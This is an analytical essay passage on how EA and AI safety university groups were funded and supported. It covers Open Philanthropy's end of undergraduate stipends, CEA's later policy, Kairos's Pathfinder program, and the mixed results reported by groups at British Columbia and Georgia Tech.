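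The program moved to CEA mostly because funding student groups well took a lot of staff time, and Rose's team had a growing number of other areas to cover. CEA was already mentoring organizers and meeting them at retreats, so it knew much more about them. Rose considered Open Philanthropy "an okay home" for the program but not an excellent one, and stressed that Open Philanthropy still valued student groups as much as before.

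Rose found the decision on stipends harder. Open Philanthropy had surveyed organizers it funded, and on average they reported that stipends increased their motivation, effectiveness and hours worked. Some would not have organized at all without one. Rose described the effect as substantive but not enormous. The same organizers often reported that people on campus had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves avoided mentioning the stipends to other students for fear of such a reaction. Rose observed that student groups in other fields rarely pay undergraduates. Organizers already had to explain unusual ideas, and Rose didn't want them to have to defend their pay as well.

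Rose gave no figures from this survey, not even the number of respondents, so outsiders could not weigh the benefit against the harm. The evidence for both came from people receiving the money. They had an obvious reason to say that it helped, which makes their reports of embarrassment a bit more convincing, but they could only guess what other students thought. Open Philanthropy would have learned more by asking students who came to one meeting and never returned.

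### Cost-effectiveness and appearances

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, objected within hours. He argued that if stipends were a good use of money, ending them to seem frugal was itself wasteful. Instead of telling newcomers that they were paid because it was cost-effective, which is the kind of reasoning an EA group exists to teach, organizers would have the harder task of explaining why their funder had set that reasoning aside because people found it weird. Habryka predicted that this would lose more respect in the long run than the stipends had.

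Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, called the argument circular. He argued that Open Philanthropy would be compromising its principles only if it believed the change did less good overall, and it evidently believed the change did more good once it counted the effect on how students saw the groups. It might have weighed that effect wrongly, but that would be an ordinary mistake. Habryka answered that almost any concession to appearances could be defended this way, and that in this case the benefit depended on the ignorance of the people the group hoped to inform.

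A third commenter, David T, questioned whether the stipends had been cost-effective to begin with, since paid organizers might do more than volunteers but not enough to justify the cost. David T also argued that an organizer's main job is to attract people to an altruistic movement, so anything that makes the group less attractive makes the organizer worse at that job. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy staff had in the past rated student group funding above most of their other grants, and offered to reconsider if they no longer did.

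Stein-Perlman and David T have the better of the logic. If pay puts off potential members, that is a cost of the stipend like any other. Suppose that it makes organizers 20% more productive but drives away one in six of the students who would have joined. The group ends up the same size as it would have been with volunteers, and the funder has paid for nothing. Whether anything like this happened is a factual question, and Rose's summary doesn't answer it. Habryka's prediction about long-run respect is also untested. (One commenter urged readers to bear in mind a wider conflict between Lightcone and Good Ventures, which appeared to have stopped funding it. That may explain the tone of the objection, but it has no bearing on whether Habryka was right.)

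It is still a notable change from 2022, when Zabel preferred to explain unusual spending rather than avoid it. Rose's team continued to pay for food and retreats, which are also unusual at some universities, because it thought they had greater benefits relative to their costs.

### Students who need the money

The objection about poorer students is harder to answer. Jason, the reader who had asked CEA for its total spending, pointed out that organizing a group is a common first step toward a job in EA. If only students with other financial support can afford to organize, the movement will lose good people. Jason proposed keeping stipends for those with financial need, at no more than the usual wage for student work on their campus. A funder could use financial aid records as a rough test of need, or ask whether the student was giving up a paid job.

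Weronika, the only organizer of a new group, made a similar case in a comment on CEA's announcement, Centre for Effective Altruism (2024). Weronika was not especially poor but had expected to need a job before long, and a part-time grant from Open Philanthropy was the main thing that allowed the group to start. Another commenter guessed that few applicants were in real financial difficulty. A third thought this was the wrong threshold, and cited a survey of 10,000 students in which 56% of full-time British undergraduates had paid work, for an average of 14.5 hours a week. Many of Open Philanthropy's grantees spent almost exactly that much time on their groups, so plenty of students without unusual hardship would have to choose between paid work and organizing.

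Joris Pijpers agreed that stipends probably determined whether some people organized at all, and thought the important question was how many. Open Philanthropy's survey must have contained at least a rough answer. Rose's reasons for continuing to pay graduate students also support Jason's case. One was that graduate students give up more by organizing, which is also true of undergraduates who would otherwise be earning a wage. Paying by need would still cause some awkwardness on campus, but a student wage for those who need it is much easier to defend than $27 an hour for anyone.

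### CEA's policy since then

CEA had already stopped offering stipends through its mentorship program, so Open Philanthropy's withdrawal left part-time organizers of EA groups without a regular source of pay. In its December announcement, CEA said financial support could be valuable but accepted that it had the downsides Rose described. For the time being, CEA lacked the capacity to set up a system for paying part-time organizers. It promised to consult organizers and hoped to publish its thinking by summer 2025. It had also taken over paying the two full-time organizers of EA university groups.

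CEA does not appear to have published that analysis or announced a final decision, but its *Group Support Grants* page, updated after a pause in payments in mid-2025, rules out stipends and salaries. The page refers organizers who want pay to a list of other funders. CEA's grants are also smaller than Open Philanthropy's, which had gone as high as $40,000 a year. The default for a larger group is $4,500 to $9,000, adjusted for local costs. An undergraduate working 15 hours a week for 30 weeks at Open Philanthropy's last rates would have earned $9,450 to $12,150, more than CEA now gives most large groups in total.

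The mentorship program remains unpaid too, though CEA asks students to get in touch if that affects their ability to apply.

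## What happened to AI safety student groups

Open Philanthropy passed its EA groups to CEA at the end of 2024. Most of the groups it kept worked on AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophes. Such groups were new. *AI Safety University Groups*, an early appeal for students to start them, mentions nine that had run an introductory AI safety course, when about 50 EA groups had run an introductory EA course. By 2026 there were nearly 100 AI safety groups.

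### Why Open Philanthropy wanted separate groups

In their 2022 post on the new fellowships, Bergal and Zabel gave several reasons to fund groups with no EA label. Zabel observed that most people working on longtermist projects had come to them through EA's philosophical arguments and had spent years helping others do the same. Zabel thought that if these people had started from evidence that AI might soon become dangerous, most would simply have told relevant people about the danger instead of recruiting through moral philosophy. Many people already feel that human extinction would be terrible and need "no fancy philosophy" to want to prevent it. Global health and farm animal welfare had also attracted valuable people who were not especially committed to EA.

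Zabel also thought groups were strongest when their organizers knew the subject well and cared about it. Some students would rather study one problem in depth than run a general EA group, and Open Philanthropy would not reach them if it funded only EA groups.

Zabel also expected a well-paid organizer to look less odd in an AI safety group, because people associate AI with high tech salaries and because the group doesn't imply that it has found the best use of money. But Open Philanthropy later decided to end undergraduate stipends, including those for AI safety groups.

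Separate AI safety groups also partly address Dave Banerjee's complaint that EA groups steered newcomers toward AI safety, because students who join them know beforehand which problem the organizers care about.

### From a CEA pilot to Kairos

In 2023 CEA began matching AI safety organizers with mentors through OSP, mainly because nobody else was doing it. That December, *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023) described dozens of active groups and dozens of organizations trying to bring people into the field, with no single organization coordinating the early stages. CEA hired Agustín Covarrubias in February 2024 to build such an organization.

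Covarrubias first wanted AI safety organizers to have everything CEA already gave EA organizers, starting with a library of guides. He thought they would also need things EA groups did not, such as technical training and different ways of explaining themselves to the public. OSP was a poor fit for this work because outsiders saw it as an EA program, so he planned to turn the pilot into a separate Fieldbuilder Support Program (FSP).

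By April 2024, CEA was advertising for a second co-founder to help turn the project into an independent organization. It argued that AI safety groups had mostly copied EA groups, and it cited early evidence, which it did not describe, that some of the methods transferred poorly. An independent organization could also reach organizers with no interest in EA. Pijpers and colleagues also presented the spin-off as part of an effort to keep CEA focused on groups built around EA's general principles.

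Covarrubias and Neav Topaz left at the start of August to form Kairos. In its launch post, Kairos described an FSP that worked much like OSP, with three weeks of mentoring that usually continued for the rest of the semester. Kairos also took over SPAR, a part-time program in which beginners do research with experienced AI safety researchers. The first independent round of FSP accepted 35 organizers from 31 groups. OSP, the program FSP had come from, accepted 97 organizers from 66 groups that fall, so FSP was already reaching almost half as many groups.

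### Kairos takes over the funding

Open Philanthropy kept funding AI safety groups for another year because it had not seen a good candidate to take over. In July 2025, it announced that Kairos now had the team and track record to take on most of these groups. Open Philanthropy also thought organizers benefited from more active support than it had been able to give.

Kairos combined the money and the mentoring in the Pathfinder Fellowship. According to *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025), each group would initially get $500, then further funding based on a budget its organizers drafted with their mentor. Experienced organizers could apply for money alone. Kairos expected to keep roughly the same acceptance bar and similar funding levels for groups. Only selected graduate students could get stipends.

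For a group without its own legal entity, Open Philanthropy had paid a grant into an organizer's bank account. Under the new system, the group would instead receive a payment card with a spending limit. This made taxes simpler and let Kairos see where the money went. But an organizer may be less frank about a failing group when talking to a mentor who works for the program that funds it, or when answering a survey Kairos runs.

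### The organizers' own views

In 2024, organizers from 13 AI safety groups pooled what they had learned. They estimated that there were about 70 such groups worldwide, up from almost none a few years earlier, and noted that many had started inside EA groups and later become more independent. Seven groups wrote retrospectives. About 15 organizers then voted on 21 claims at OASIS, a workshop for AI safety group organizers.

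Nine organizers disagreed with the claim that it was fine to co-host socials or coworking sessions with the campus EA club, and 3.5 agreed (one vote was apparently split). Some thought that students curious about AI might stay away because of EA, or that EA's reputation would damage their own. Others valued the motivation that came from contact with EA, especially where the same people ran both clubs. In their write-up, the organizers called the case for actively keeping a distance from EA uncertain and suggested occasional joint events as a compromise.

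They had no objection to other clubs in general, and voted 8 to 0.5 in favor of trying to collaborate with a campus AI ethics club. They were not avoiding EA to look more moderate, since they voted 9 to 0.5 for mentioning catastrophic risks explicitly in advertising.

These opinions came mostly from people who ran large, established groups, and nobody compared groups that worked with an EA club to groups that didn't. A new group may need the EA club more. The founders of an AI safety group at the University of British Columbia looked for their first teammates in the EA club, among other places.

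### Strong demand at British Columbia

Lucy and Josh describe in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* how they started one in their final year. They got the idea in May 2024 at a workshop in California, where they met students who already ran AI safety groups. They joined FSP before the school year began, and it helped them plan the year and apply for funding.

The organizers had hoped to get one to three students really excited about AI safety. More than 50 people came to the launch event, about 50 took part in their programs and more than 150 joined their Slack. They accepted 32 of the 58 applicants to the first round of their technical introductory course.

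Far fewer people seemed ready to change their careers. At the first and last sessions of the course, participants rated how much they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rating rose from 3.41 (22 responses) to 3.69 (16 responses), and the median stayed at 3.5.

Even this small increase may not be real. The ratings were anonymous, and there were six fewer at the end. If the 16 people who answered at the end had given the same ratings at the start, and the other six had averaged about 2.7, the absence of those six would explain the whole increase.

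Josh had expected strong arguments about AI risk to persuade many students, since students often put little thought into choosing a career. He suspected that paid jobs in the field seemed out of reach, and British Columbia had no interested faculty or nearby AI safety organizations that might have made those jobs seem attainable. The founders had also defined AI safety broadly enough to include bias and deepfakes. Most members cared more about those problems than about extinction, so the attendance figures overstate interest in the risks the founders had in mind.

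Still, the founders knew of about seven former participants who now worked in AI safety, and guessed that the group had helped lead at least some of them to that work.

### An unusually good year at Georgia Tech

The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative reported better results. In 2025–26 it placed more than 15 members in paid fellowships and full-time jobs, at places ranging from METR, which evaluates AI models, to Georgia's House of Representatives. Khire, yix and colleagues called the year an outlier in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*. Their total is not directly comparable with British Columbia's seven, because it includes temporary fellowships and comes from an older group.

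Demand had also grown. Yixiong and Parv report in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that the group received just over 160 applications for its technical introductory course in 2024–25. The following year it received 238, plus 121 for a new policy course. Many participants dropped out in 2025–26, and the technical discussion groups ended at about half their starting size.

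Khire and colleagues gave much of the credit to spending time with a few promising people. One student became an organizer after a dinner with another organizer and is now METR's chief of staff. In contrast, about 40 people joined study groups for a demanding technical curriculum with little supervision, and only 2 of them still worked with the student group. It has since dropped the format.

They also noticed that almost everyone who had completed a competitive fellowship, or seemed likely to stay in the field, had shown an early interest in AI safety. This fits what happened at British Columbia. Neither group seems to have persuaded many indifferent students. The groups were probably more useful to students already inclined toward the field who needed contacts, advice or reassurance that they were good enough. Some of those students would have entered the field without a group, though perhaps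 more slowly.

### Kairos in 2026

By September 2026, Kairos had raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) for two years of work. Kairos (2026) reported that its program for organizers had grown from 15 participants a semester to more than 100. The 15 probably refers to the pilot at CEA, since Kairos's first independent round already had 35. In fall 2025, Kairos had 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries.

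The number of groups is harder to track. While FSP was still running, Kairos described a network of about 50 groups, fewer than the 70 or so that organizers had counted in 2024. Kairos' September 2026 job advertisement, *Head of Groups*, refers to growth from "a few dozen to nearly 100". The figure of 50 may include only groups that Kairos was in touch with. The number of groups roughly doubled if the baseline is 50, or grew by about 40% if it is 70.

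The advertisement also mentions $9.5 million to support these groups over the next two years, more than the total Open Philanthropy recommended for all student groups from 2022 to April 2024. Split equally among 100 groups, that would be $47,500 per group each year, at least five times CEA's default for a larger EA group. However, Kairos may spend some of the money on regional organizers and starting new groups.

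The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, found that only 37 of the top 100 American universities had an AI safety student group. Until now, a group has usually depended on a rare student deciding to start one without much initial guidance, so the initiative plans to find capable students at the other universities and persuade them to found groups.

### Are students contributing sooner?

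Kairos once worried that students would take too long to become useful if transformative AI arrived soon. It had estimated that the most promising people it supported needed one to three years to start having an impact. By 2026 it had lowered its estimate to five to nine months, which made it much keener to invest in university groups.

The new estimate covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, which for Pathfinder might mean the top 30%. In a comment on Yixiong and Parv's post, an organizer from the University of Chicago's group thought a beginner would probably still need three years or more to reach an organization doing good research.

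Kairos published no data behind the estimate, and its rapid growth could have made the figure too low. Anyone who joined Pathfinder in fall 2025 and had a job by September 2026 found it in about a year or less. If Kairos looked mainly at people who had already moved into the field, it would have counted those who moved quickly and missed those who would take longer. Following each cohort for the same length of time would avoid this.

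Even so, people may well be moving faster. Kairos reported that more students were leaving university for direct work and more professionals were leaving well-paid jobs. But it attributed the change mainly to greater urgency about AI, which its mentoring did not create.

### Would the groups have grown anyway?

Much of the growth came from outside the support programs. In March 2023, Nyandoro reported in *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team* that Harvard's group had grown to 35 students amid rising public concern about AI. That December, before CEA hired him, Covarrubias wrote of "extreme growth of public interest". The organizers' count of about 70 groups dates from the year Kairos was founded, so Kairos cannot have caused most of the rise from almost none. Open Philanthropy's grants and CEA's mentoring may have contributed, though.

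Interest has kept rising since. SPAR received 6,000 applications for one round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many applicants cited recent events such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Some founders come to AI safety through public writing and online courses. *Reflections on building an AI policy student group* is by a George Washington University student who read the essay series *Situational Awareness*, took a course from the training organization BlueDot Impact and later started a group.

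Yet after several years of this, 63 of the top 100 American universities still had no AI safety group. Public interest may bring in members, but somebody has to book rooms and lead discussions. Mentoring and money plausibly make it easier for a willing student to start a group, and help the group run better courses. Lucy and Josh thought free dinners, which a small grant can pay for, might explain why so many of their participants kept coming.

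There is little direct evidence for this. On Pathfinder's website, an organizer in Brazil says that without the program their group would not exist, or would have been about five times less impactful. This is one testimonial, and Kairos chose it for a page aimed at applicants. The Seeding Initiative, which has published a list of 36 priority universities, could produce better evidence by choosing at random which ones to approach first and comparing them with the rest a year later.

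Kairos also used an AI agent to trace the careers of past participants and checked the results by hand. It found about 80 people in full-time roles at core AI safety organizations. Kairos believes it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of these moves, because many of the people had dealt with no other program in the field and because of surveys it ran before and after its programs, which it has not published. The 80 come from all of Kairos's programs, including SPAR, whose applicants have already decided to try AI safety research, so the total is weak evidence of student groups' effect.

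A commenter on Kairos's announcement questioned whether such moves are always good, since some of the people Kairos trains might end up making AI more capable, and the programs could then speed up the technology they are meant to make safer. An organizer of another university group replied that Kairos screens applicants for their motives, and that safety research is so neglected that an extra safety researcher outweighs an extra capabilities researcher. Neither had figures on where people went after the programs.

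### After undergraduate stipends

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of ending stipends for undergraduates. The number of organizers in Kairos's program roughly tripled between fall 2024 and 2026, but this doesn't show that pay was unnecessary, because Kairos also took over the funding of groups and public interest surged over the same period. Comparing undergraduates with graduate students, who could still apply for stipends, would be more informative, particularly if it covered hours worked and how long people stayed.

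Lack of time still seems to deter founders. The Seeding Initiative lists two main drawbacks of starting a group: the time it takes and the fear of becoming "the AI safety person" on campus. It has proposed sending volunteers from other groups to take over some of the work. Yixiong and Parv thought stipends for discussion leaders were a worthwhile way to attract qualified people. Neither they nor the Seeding Initiative estimated how many undergraduates had decided against organizing because they needed a paid job.
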